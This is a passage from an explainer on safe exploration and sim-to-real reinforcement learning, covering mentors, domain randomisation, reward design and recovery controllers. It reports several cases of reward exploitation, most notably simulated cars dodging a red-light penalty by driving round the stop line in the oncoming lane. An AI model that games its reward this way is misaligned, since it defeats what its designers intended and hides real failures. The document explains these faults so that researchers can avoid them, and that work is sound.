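An untrained car would drive less safely than a person, so it would have its hundred crashes sooner. If it were ten times as dangerous, it would need only 900 million miles, but about as many people would die because it would still crash a hundred times. Crashes would also become rarer as the agent improved, so it would take longer to collect more of them. A car ten times safer than a human driver would need 91 billion miles to have another hundred.

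An agent that drives a car can learn a lot from events less serious than fatal crashes. American police record around 6 million crashes a year, about one every half a million miles, and most of them kill no one. Sudden braking is even more common. But these milder events have to resemble the serious ones. Scraping a bollard in a car park probably teaches the agent very little about a pedestrian on an unlit road.

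### Knowing where the traps are

An agent with a little prior knowledge can probably recognise some harmful actions in advance. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers can write such knowledge directly into a machine, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever its learned policy recommends. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

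Instead of listing dangers, designers can require that the agent always be able to return to earlier states. Moldovan and Abbeel build on a property called ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. The parcel yard is ergodic as long as somebody carries the robot back up the stairs. Most exploration methods with a mathematical guarantee assume ergodicity, often as a technicality, but the guarantee no longer holds when the assumption is false, as it is for a helicopter that can crash and be unable to fly back to where it started.

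Moldovan and Abbeel's agent doesn't know exactly how its environment works, but it assigns a probability to each possibility. They call a way of exploring δ-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random moment, could still get home with probability at least δ. The agent also needs a single plan for getting home that accounts for everything it is unsure about, because knowing that some way back exists isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which one it is.

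One example is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees a square's height only when it is next to that square. In one position, moving east would leave the agent unable to return if a particular unseen square had one of its five possible heights, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. An agent that requires certainty doesn't make the move, but one that requires a low enough probability of safety (δ) does.

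Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore had the agent check a stricter condition that is quick to compute, which can make the agent too cautious. In the grid example, the agent overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover, with a height map of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so any crater could trap it. The test measured how much the rover's exploration had reduced uncertainty about the terrain after 15,000 steps.

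| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned less than the three that had one, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among those three, safety and learning did conflict, as people often expect, and the least careful rover learned the most.

The rover started with the map from orbit, a good estimate of the map's errors, and sensors that measured slopes before it drove onto them. Even so, no rover could explore without some risk of being stranded, and a 2 percent risk is acceptable for a rover but wouldn't be for a passenger. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta et al., 2016) requires different prior knowledge. Its agent starts with some states that it knows are safe and explores outwards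 from them, taking only actions that it has good evidence are also safe.

### An agent that has to try everything

If the agent starts with no such knowledge and we still want it to learn to act as well as possible, it will be destroyed or incapacitated, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Their theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent must eventually do as well as anyone could from the agent's current position. This standard is lenient in that an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it, because nothing it could do would help. But it is still demanding, because the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, however strange.

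The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent cannot get close to the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Without it, an agent that had found a way to get near-maximum reward forever could safely stop exploring.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried an action 1,000 times, with poor results, and never tries it again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the action's 1,001st trial, then pay the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments. If it gives up on the action, it would never get the maximum reward that follows the 1,001st trial in the second environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to try the action again. The same reasoning applies after 1,001 trials and every later number, and to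 sequences of actions as well as single ones.

The rest of the argument is like the one for the agent with ten actions. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to carry out a sequence of actions that has, say, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, it will keep carrying out that sequence. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most 0.005 percent. With no limit on the number of attempts, destruction is certain. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunities stop, so that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent as incapacitated, on the grounds that a person or an autopilot unable to cause a fatal accident would have lost most of their ordinary abilities.

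No practical robot meets the theorem's standard of asymptotic optimality, or needs to. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he would never find out, but he didn't jump, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

An agent that weighs probabilities can decide to stop exploring before it learns which action is better. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50 percent probability to that date never coming. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the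 date never coming rises to 99 percent. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the second action again and doesn't find out if its reward changes to 1 at step 5,000.

That is sensible behaviour, but the theorem means that designers who build cautious agents can't also guarantee that those agents will learn to act optimally everywhere. Cohen and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for their own agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring and hands over more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over falls to zero. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. Mentee is an idealised agent, because it weighs every computable environment, which no real computer could do. Its guarantee also requires that the mentor's policy is among the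 ones it considers from the start.

### What asking for help makes possible

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell them apart beforehand. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here. A guarantee requires assuming that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent knows something in advance, or that it can get help.

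The research on help began with a simpler setting, where the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces one situation after another. Each time, it can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never sees the probabilities, just as in real life we find out whether a catastrophe happened, and perhaps notice a few close calls, but don't learn how likely it was.

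The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the agent is in situation s and copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a fixed number L times the distance between s and s′. In the later paper's X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one should be good for the other. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the two situations wouldn't be similar, and a better distance measure would place them further apart.

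A mentor and local generalization are still not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero over time, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. We can put numbers on their construction by spreading situations evenly along a line and cutting it into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help the agent tell which is safe in the next.

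Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 steps with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of getting through all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The agent fails because it has too much to learn from so few questions, even though no single mistake is very dangerous.

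The positive result therefore requires that the mentor's behaviour isn't too complicated. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a family that the agent knows and that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. (Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns a family of policies can fit.) The agent then proceeds as follows:

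1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current situation.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it saw the mentor take that action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.

The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help.

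Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with permanent consequences, no restarts and infinitely many states. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it again asks the mentor less and less often. They believe this is the first such proof for infinitely many states. Earlier results with mentors also allowed permanent mistakes, but only with a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every state.

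Under the proof, this could take a very long time. Suppose it takes n numbers to describe a situation. For avoiding catastrophe, the 2025 paper's bounds on both the extra risk and the share of questions shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring the other factors in the bounds, we can calculate how many steps this term takes to fall to 1 percent.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Steps needed | At one step per second |
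|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 3 years |
| 2 | 10¹² | 32,000 years |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | far longer than the age of the universe |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent in a well-behaved environment might become independent much sooner. But judging by the table, an agent with a camera and a complicated job could need its mentor for as long as anyone uses it.

The proofs also assume that the mentor is always available and answers before anything in the environment changes. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that an agent may need to explore too often for a person to check every action, or too fast for them to judge, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A surgical robot can perhaps pause, but a car on a motorway has fewer safe options.

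Finally, the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a dangerous mentor can end up just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues say that anyone using AI in high-stakes settings should make sure there is a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

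## Training in simulation and what happens to the reward there

Most engineers can't keep a mentor beside every robot, so they move the trial and error into simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. In a simulated yard, the parcel robot can fall down the stairwell ten thousand times, and each fall takes a fraction of a second of computing. A simulator directly removes only the second of the four premises behind the case against real-world learning, that some actions do grave or permanent harm. The other three still hold, including the need for many trials.

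### From the simulator to the machine

OpenAI's robot hand is an old but well-documented example, and later systems follow much the same procedure. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. Each time it succeeded, it got a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

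The researchers first built a simulator to keep the untrained policy away from an expensive robot hand. They adjusted the model to match measurements of the real hand, but it was still rough. For example, it applied force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons. They also withheld sensor readings that they couldn't simulate. The real fingertips sense touch through fluid pressure, which also varies with temperature and air pressure, so the policy received no touch readings.

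The researchers then wrote a reward, because a physics engine does not score a dropped block as worse than a held one. The hand received a reward of 5 for reaching a target orientation and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. At each step, it also received a reward equal to the decrease in the angle between the block's orientation and the target.

Next they varied the physics at random, a technique called domain randomisation. At the start of each attempt, the program drew new values for friction, joint damping and mass, with masses ranging from half to one and a half times the usual figure, and altered gravity slightly. During the attempt it added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. This protects against a policy that works only with one simulator's particular numbers.

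Training ran on about 6,000 processor cores and produced roughly two years of simulated experience every hour. Learning still took many trials, but running them in simulation avoided years of waiting and repeated repairs to a physical hand.

Each policy then ran for ten trials on the real hand. Such tests catch errors in the simulator that nobody thought of. For instance, an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. Testing also damages the robot, and Andrychowicz and colleagues name broken hardware as one of their main difficulties.

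Finally, engineers deploy the policy with learning switched off. The robot stops exploring and keeps the policy they tested. It no longer needs a reward, so nobody has to measure one in the real world. A fixed policy can still adapt a little if it has memory. After one such policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its network's internal state was enough to predict, in 80 percent of cases, whether the block was bigger or smaller than average. On the real robot hand, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets in a row, and two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3.

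*DexMani* (2026), a system for rotating objects with a robot hand, follows the same procedure and does no learning on the real robot. It uses touch, but reduces each reading to contact or no contact, which is easier to simulate than pressure.

### How much experience, and how many attempts

Driving simulators have reached a much larger scale. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple in which one policy controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. The policy learns by self-play, practising against copies of itself. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to drive a real car.

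| System | Simulated experience | Training time | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand, fixed physics | about 3 years | 1.5 hours | Yes |
| OpenAI's hand, randomised physics | about 100 years | 50 hours | Yes |
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | under 10 days | No |
| Tartu, two policies | 57 and 630 years | 8–10 days each | No |

*DeXtreme* (2022), which also trained a robot hand, reports about 42 years of simulated experience. Gigaflow's policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles) in simulation, which would take the imaginary 100-car fleet in the RAND calculation about 45 years. An untrained policy would also be too dangerous to put on a public road. At the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, the whole simulated run cost less than $8,000.

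These figures are for one successful training run, and engineers rarely succeed the first time. Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, gives this as one reason trial and error on a real system is often impractical, even when it is safe. Companies may need several approvals to try a new policy in an online recommendation service, and collecting data in a clinical trial easily takes months. The data may also be too limited to learn from, because the people who run the system restrict what the agent can try. Reinforcement learning algorithms are also fragile. Even in simulation, Jiang's students often need weeks or months of attempts to get their first code working on a new problem.

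An engineer who tried ten reward functions on the hand would use about 1,000 years of simulated experience, but only three weeks of computing. On real robots, someone would also have to supervise each attempt. Park and colleagues list the tasks involved, including keeping the robot safe, resetting it after each trial and checking that it hasn't found a way to hack its reward.

Jiang distinguishes two uses for a simulator. A "digital twin" copies the real system closely enough that engineers can deploy the policy they train in it. A "vibe simulator" captures only the essentials. Engineers use it to rehearse the whole process of collecting data, training and evaluating, then discard the policy and train a new one on data from the real system. Jiang noticed the difference when he suggested building a simulator for a wireless network. His collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect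 would be a huge research project, but Jiang had only wanted a simple simulator for testing the method.

If the real system supplies only old recordings, a rehearsal in simulation must also be limited to simulated recordings, or it will test a method that nobody can use on the real system. An engineer who trains a policy in a digital twin can ignore that limit and run millions of trials. The reward that engineers write for the twin shapes the policy they deploy. After a rehearsal, the final policy can still learn from native rewards, with all the dangers of doing so.

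### Why somebody has to write the reward

A simulator of a real yard has no native rewards, because it has no customers who pay and no garage that charges for repairs. An engineer can program a simulated repair bill, but the engineer then chooses how much to charge for a fall. Training in a simulator therefore needs a designed task reward.

That reward is often too sparse to learn from, as it was for Park and colleagues' simulated hand, so engineers add shaping rewards. The safety problem then becomes one of specification. The robot no longer has to break anything to learn how bad a fall is, but it learns from a penalty that somebody wrote down, which may not match the harm a real fall would do.

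The reward for OpenAI's hand contains both kinds. The 5 for a target and the −20 for a drop state the goal, and the reward for progress guides the hand towards it. If d is the angle to the target before a step and d′ the angle after it, the progress reward is d − d′, which we can split into two parts:

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′

The first part is potential-based shaping with Φ = −d, so by the shaping theorem it doesn't change the best policy. The second is a small penalty for every step that the block spends away from its target, which slightly favours speed and is tiny when γ is close to 1. As long as the target stays the same, turning the block one way and back again gives no net reward, so the hand can't collect reward by repeating a movement, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

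Gigaflow's reward has nine terms. Some directly reward what a driver should do, such as reaching the destination without hitting anything. Another rewards forward progress, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this term sped up early training and helped prevent gridlock. They also gave each simulated driver its own random weights for most of the terms and supplied those weights to the policy as inputs. A user can therefore make the finished policy more or less cautious by changing the weights, without retraining it. Engineers can wait to choose the weights until they see how the car drives, but someone still has to choose them, and people disagree. CARLA's scoring penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another car, while nuPlan, another driving benchmark, does not penalize it.

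The Gigaflow team limited red lights to 10 seconds in training to work around a flaw in the reward. Because of discounting, a long wait at a red light can reduce the return by more than the penalty for driving through it. As an invented example, suppose reaching a destination just past the light gives a reward of 10, running the light has a penalty of 5, and γ is 0.99 for each step of 0.3 seconds. Driving through now is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Waiting 10 seconds is worth 10 × 0.99³³, or about 7.2, so the car waits. Waiting a minute is worth only about 1.3, so it drives through. The policy decides from what it currently observes, and the team found that it also waited at much longer lights in tests.

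Engineers can also make a penalty too large. In a webinar for the company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin described two-legged robots whose largest penalty in training is for falling over. They stay upright by taking many small, stuttering steps, a habit he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome". In the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised, the penalties for crashing were too small.

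### Games, human examples and other exceptions

This reasoning doesn't apply to board games. A computer can reproduce the entire game of Go, so the simulator is the same as the world where the agent will work, and the rules determine who has won. Once engineers have chosen a rule set, the reward can't give the wrong weight to anything outside the game. Jiang remarks that many researchers care only about applications that, like this one, are themselves simulations.

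Sparse rewards are also less of a problem in such games. A program that plays against its own copy wins about half its games, even when it plays badly at first, so it can learn from a reward given only at the end of each game. A robot hand that moves at random may never succeed, and so may never receive a sparse reward. The need for shaping varies even among robots, since Park and colleagues' humanoid kept most of its score with a sparse reward.

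In other cases, engineers base part of the reward on recordings of people. Morgenstein attributes the smoothest humanoid gaits to rewards for matching motion-capture data, which engineers adapt to the robot's body. For driving, *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy which only maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It adds a reward for driving like a human, derived from a large model of human traffic. These rewards contain information from the real world, but engineers still design them. They depend on how people moved in the recordings, and they don't change if the robot breaks something.

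*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested driving policies among cars controlled by a standard traffic formula. Policies trained on 100 maps by self-play alone had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9 percent. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the rate to 16.8 percent, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 percent.

### The reality gap

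When a policy earns a high return in the simulator but a low one on the real machine, the likely reason is the reality gap, the difference between how the two behave. OpenAI measured this directly by running the same policy on a simulated and a real robot hand. With a block, the policy reached a median of 50 targets in a row in simulation, the most a trial allowed, and 13 on the real hand. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten trials, which ranged from 1 target to 50. The mean fell from 43.4 in simulation to 18.8 on the real hand. With an eight-sided prism, the median fell from 30 to 5.

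*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) traces such gaps to differences in what the agent observes and in what its actions do. For example, most simulators carry out an action instantly, while real motors take time to respond. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017), small errors also accumulate over many steps, so the simulated path drifts from the real one. If a parcel robot turned 1 degree too far in each square, the error would hardly matter in the six-square yard, but the robot would be far off course after a hundred squares.

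### When the agent learns the simulator's mistakes

Errors in a simulator are a problem even when they are random, and a learning agent makes them worse because training favours whatever raises the return. If an error raises the return, the agent will tend to end up in the situations where it occurs.

In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible for a real car, because the simulator put no limit on the tyres' grip. The researchers added friction, so a car that entered a bend too fast ran wide. They also varied the strength of the steering and accelerator by up to 10 percent, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Without that last change, policies transferred to CARLA, another simulator, steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress, even before a real car was involved.

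Some of their cars also exploited a fault in the reward. The program detected a driver running a red light by checking whether the car crossed a stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The cars avoided the penalty by going round the line in the oncoming lane. More accurate physics in the simulator wouldn't fix this, because a real car trained with the same rule could make the same move in real traffic.

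This behaviour accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes, and the Tartu simulator didn't. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They can't fully explain the difference from Gigaflow at red lights, because as far as they know it models traffic lights in a very similar way.

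The Gigaflow team worked hard to find such faults. As the policy improved, programming errors would have caused most of the remaining crashes, so the team watched videos of the failures, fixed the bugs and trained again. Some cars had supposedly left the road by driving over gaps less than a millimetre wide that existed only in the map files.

After training, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents when every simulated driver used it on a cautious setting. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 829,000 kilometres. We can infer little about real roads from this comparison, because the other drivers there are people and a car has to recognise them through its own sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real driving, and say that real driving would first require methods for transferring the policy out of simulation.

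### Randomising, simplifying and fine-tuning

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested how much each kind of randomisation helped by retraining the policy without it and running the new policy on the real hand.

| Training | Median targets in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in masses, friction and so on | 2 |
| No delays, random pushes or similar effects | 2 |
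| No randomisation | 0 |

Each median comes from ten trials, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance. The drop to 0 is much clearer. The policy with a median of 13 needed roughly 30 times as much simulated experience as the one with a median of 0 to reach the same performance in training.

Engineers also have to decide how much to vary the simulated conditions. Suppose the parcel robot can't see whether someone has left the grating over the stairwell open. Going straight across is worth 9 if the grating is shut and −10 if it is open, while going round is always worth 7.29. If the engineer opens the simulated grating on 5 percent of trips, going straight across returns an average of 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 10 = 8.05, so the robot learns to go straight across. At 20 percent the average is 5.2, so it learns to go round. The two routes are equally good at 9 percent. The engineer's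 guess about how often the grating is open therefore affects how much danger the robot accepts, even though the reward stays the same.

Some of this work can be automated. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that made the random variations steadily more difficult during training. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy learned how to turn them. Akkaya and colleagues also improved the simulator. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, saw that the finger joints bent differently, and added simulated tendons and pulleys to correct this.

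Training in more varied surroundings also helps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, policies trained without human data had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8 percent after training on 10 maps and 5.8 percent after training on 1,000. Going from 10,000 maps to 50,000 brought no further improvement.

A more faithful simulator isn't always better for learning. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* reports that a simple simulator designed for reinforcement learning prepared a real robot for a pivoting task better than high-fidelity ones did. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that pursuing fidelity can tie a team to one simulator, because measurements fitted to one may not carry over to another. They add that copying the real robot's limits too early can spoil exploration.

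Morgenstein's webinar gives an example of this. A controller pushes a robot's joint towards the position the policy requests, and engineers can set how hard it pushes. A stiff setting often works best on real hardware, but it makes nearly every random request from an untrained policy drive the motor to its limit in one direction or the other, so the robot rarely tries anything in between. Morgenstein recommends training with a softer setting, then training a second policy to imitate the first, using the stiff setting the hardware needs.

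The remaining gap may be small enough to close by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train on the real system. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) suggests transferring the policy that performs best in simulation along with policies that explore well there, which then collect varied data on the real machine. The method uses a quarter of its real trials to measure how well the simulator's best policy performs. Fine-tuning needs far fewer real trials than training from scratch, but the agent must again explore on real hardware, so engineers must again limit the harm it can do.

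### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers can also train a neural network, called a learned world model, to predict what the robot will do next, then train the policy using those predictions as the simulation. In principle, the network could also supply the missing native reward, because it can learn to predict repair bills as well as movements, but the recordings it learns from would have to include robots that broke.

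Learned models have made some progress in robotics. The Robotic World Model, for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D, predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and commands. A later version trained policies from recorded data alone, and those policies worked on the real robot. In driving, the large self-play projects still use hand-programmed simulators. Gigaflow and the Tartu system represent traffic as simple shapes, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds camera views in a simulator called Gigapixel, which gives up some realism for speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected that within a few years engineers would be able to combine self-play with camera images generated from real data. These are research projects, so car companies may already train differently.

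Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model. (This is not the Singh who studied agents with boxes of food.) The recording released with the model covers only 200 seconds of walking, and it came from an ordinary simulator. Singh had no real robot and tested policies in a physics model he built himself.

The model predicts motion and, separately, whether the robot has fallen. Engineers still write the reward, but its total depends heavily on the predicted falls because a fall ends the trip. The recording contains no falls, and the new models Singh trained on it predicted held-out walking accurately but almost never predicted a fall. Policies trained inside these models fell in at most 0.2 percent of imagined trips, but in all 80 trips in the physics model. The policies had moved into situations far from anything in the recording.

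The later version of the Robotic World Model makes five predictions at once and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, which encourages the agent to stay where the model is reliable. This penalty is an extra reward term unrelated to walking. In one of Singh's experiments, it outweighed any reward the robot could get by walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined run after a single step.

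Singh trained another model on more data, using 6 million steps from his physics model that included noisy and random movement. The new model predicted the robot's state better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But a policy that was known to walk fell in 39 percent of imagined trips inside the new model, compared with none inside the released one. He attributes part of the problem to mistakes in his own training set-up.

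He then made 18 copies of the released model and fine-tuned each on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 of them no longer produced policies that walked. So a model can make accurate short-term predictions and still be bad for training policies. The best predictor of which copies would work was how well the known walking policy followed its commands when run inside each one. The evidence covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and a team building its first simulator may not yet have a walking policy to run.

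## Learning from real rewards with limits on harm

A robot that practises on real hardware has no reality gap, and several research groups and companies now train robots this way. So the argument that real-world trial and error leads to serious harm can't apply to every agent. Successful projects made at least one of the argument's four assumptions false, or much weaker, for their chosen task.

### A limit on average harm

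Researchers often state the safety problem by giving harm its own number. A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, charge a walking robot a cost of 1 whenever its body sinks below 10 centimetres, which indicates a fall, and 0 otherwise. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] while keeping E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

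Here E is the average over chance, each c is the cost of one step, and d is a limit that the engineer chooses. No number of deliveries can make up for costs above d, whereas good results can offset a penalty in the reward. In the driving example, about five safe crossings made up for one crash.

But the limit applies to an average. Suppose the parcel robot's owner sets d at £10 of damage per trip, without discounting. One policy scrapes a wall on every trip, doing £10 of damage each time. Another does no damage on 9,999 trips out of 10,000, but on the remaining trip it knocks somebody down the stairs, at a cost of £100,000. Both average £10 per trip, so both satisfy the constraint. Lowering d to £1 would rule out the scraping but still allow one such injury in every 100,000 trips. The average cost of the worst 1 percent of trips would at least distinguish the two policies, since it is £10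 for the first and £1,000 for the second.

The constraint also describes the policy we want at the end of training, which the robot doesn't have yet. An untrained parcel robot that picks randomly among its available moves falls on 10 trips in 11. If d allows one fall per hundred trips, the robot starts out falling about 91 times as often as the limit allows.

One common learning method trains the agent to maximise reward − λ × cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. After each batch of trips, the program raises λ if the average cost was above d and lowers it if it was below. The weight therefore goes up only after the robot has fallen. Yang and colleagues say that methods that use little knowledge of the robot's physics tend to violate their constraints during learning, especially at the start, when the policy acts at random.

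*SafeExplorer* (2026), which also concerns walking robots, rejects the idea of a budget. It aims to make falls as rare as possible instead of trading them against return, because a fall can break hardware or injure a bystander.

The constrained problem by itself doesn't remove any of the four assumptions. It defines what we want the agent to do, but the agent still needs a way to learn what harm its actions would cause without causing that harm.

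### A controller that catches the robot

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave their four-legged robot two policies. The learner tries to do the task, and a recovery policy tries only to keep the robot on its feet. The real robot weighed 12.7 kg, and training worked like this:

1. The learner chooses settings such as how often to step and where to put the feet. A conventional controller turns these into motor commands.
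2. A program checks whether the robot is close to falling. The warning signs include a body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees and a sideways speed above half a metre per second.
3. If any of these appears, the recovery policy takes over and steadies the robot.
4. A simplified model of the robot's physics predicts what the learner would do next, and the learner gets control back only if the prediction looks safe. The real robot lacked the computing power for this, so there the recovery policy simply kept control for one second.
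5. The learner loses 1 point for every step the recovery policy takes, so it has a reason to stay away from trouble.

| Task | Real training time | Steps under the recovery policy | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk using less energy | 45 minutes | 20% at first, near 0% later | 0 | 34% less energy |
| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 6.8% in the first batch | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
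| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | 82.5% at first, 67.5% later | Fewer than 5 | Up to four hops in balance |

The energy reward is native because it depends on how much energy the robot uses. The first two policies learned from scratch on the real robot, while the third had practised in simulation beforehand. Yang and colleagues didn't run most of the rival methods on the hardware, because those methods couldn't complete the ten attempts needed for one update without a fall. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls in the balancing task.

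Going 45 minutes without a fall is a good result, but the test was short. A robot that fell once every 15 minutes on average would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through it. In simulation, where training ran for much longer, the robot fell 335 times in about 13,600 attempts at the narrow walk with the same method. Predicting about a third of a second ahead, rather than not at all, cut falls from 551 to 204 and reduced the reward only slightly. Tightening the warning signs was less successful. With the strictest version, the robot still fell 275 times, and it earned less than half the reward because the recovery policy kept interrupting.

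The main assumption this method drops is that nobody can tell in advance which actions are harmful. The designers knew what a fall looks like just before it happens, and they had a controller that could usually prevent one. *SafeExplorer* similarly needs, for each new environment, a measure of how far the robot is from its normal state, the size of the safe region around that state, and a recovery policy trained beforehand. For a parcel robot, for example, someone would have to mark the stairwell as unsafe.

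The recovery policy can also make unsafe actions look safe in the training data. If the learner lunges forward and the recovery policy catches the robot, the data records a lunge followed by a soft landing, so the learner may not learn to avoid lunging. Yang and colleagues' 1-point penalty counteracts this, while *SafeExplorer* corrects the learning calculation to account for which policy was acting.

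### A person at the controls

If nobody can write down the warning signs, a person may still recognise trouble. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to do jobs such as fitting memory cards and assembling a shelf. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. An operator drives the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart from camera images.
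2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The arm practises. It gets a positive reward when the network judges the task complete, and otherwise 0, apart from a small charge for using the gripper in some tasks.
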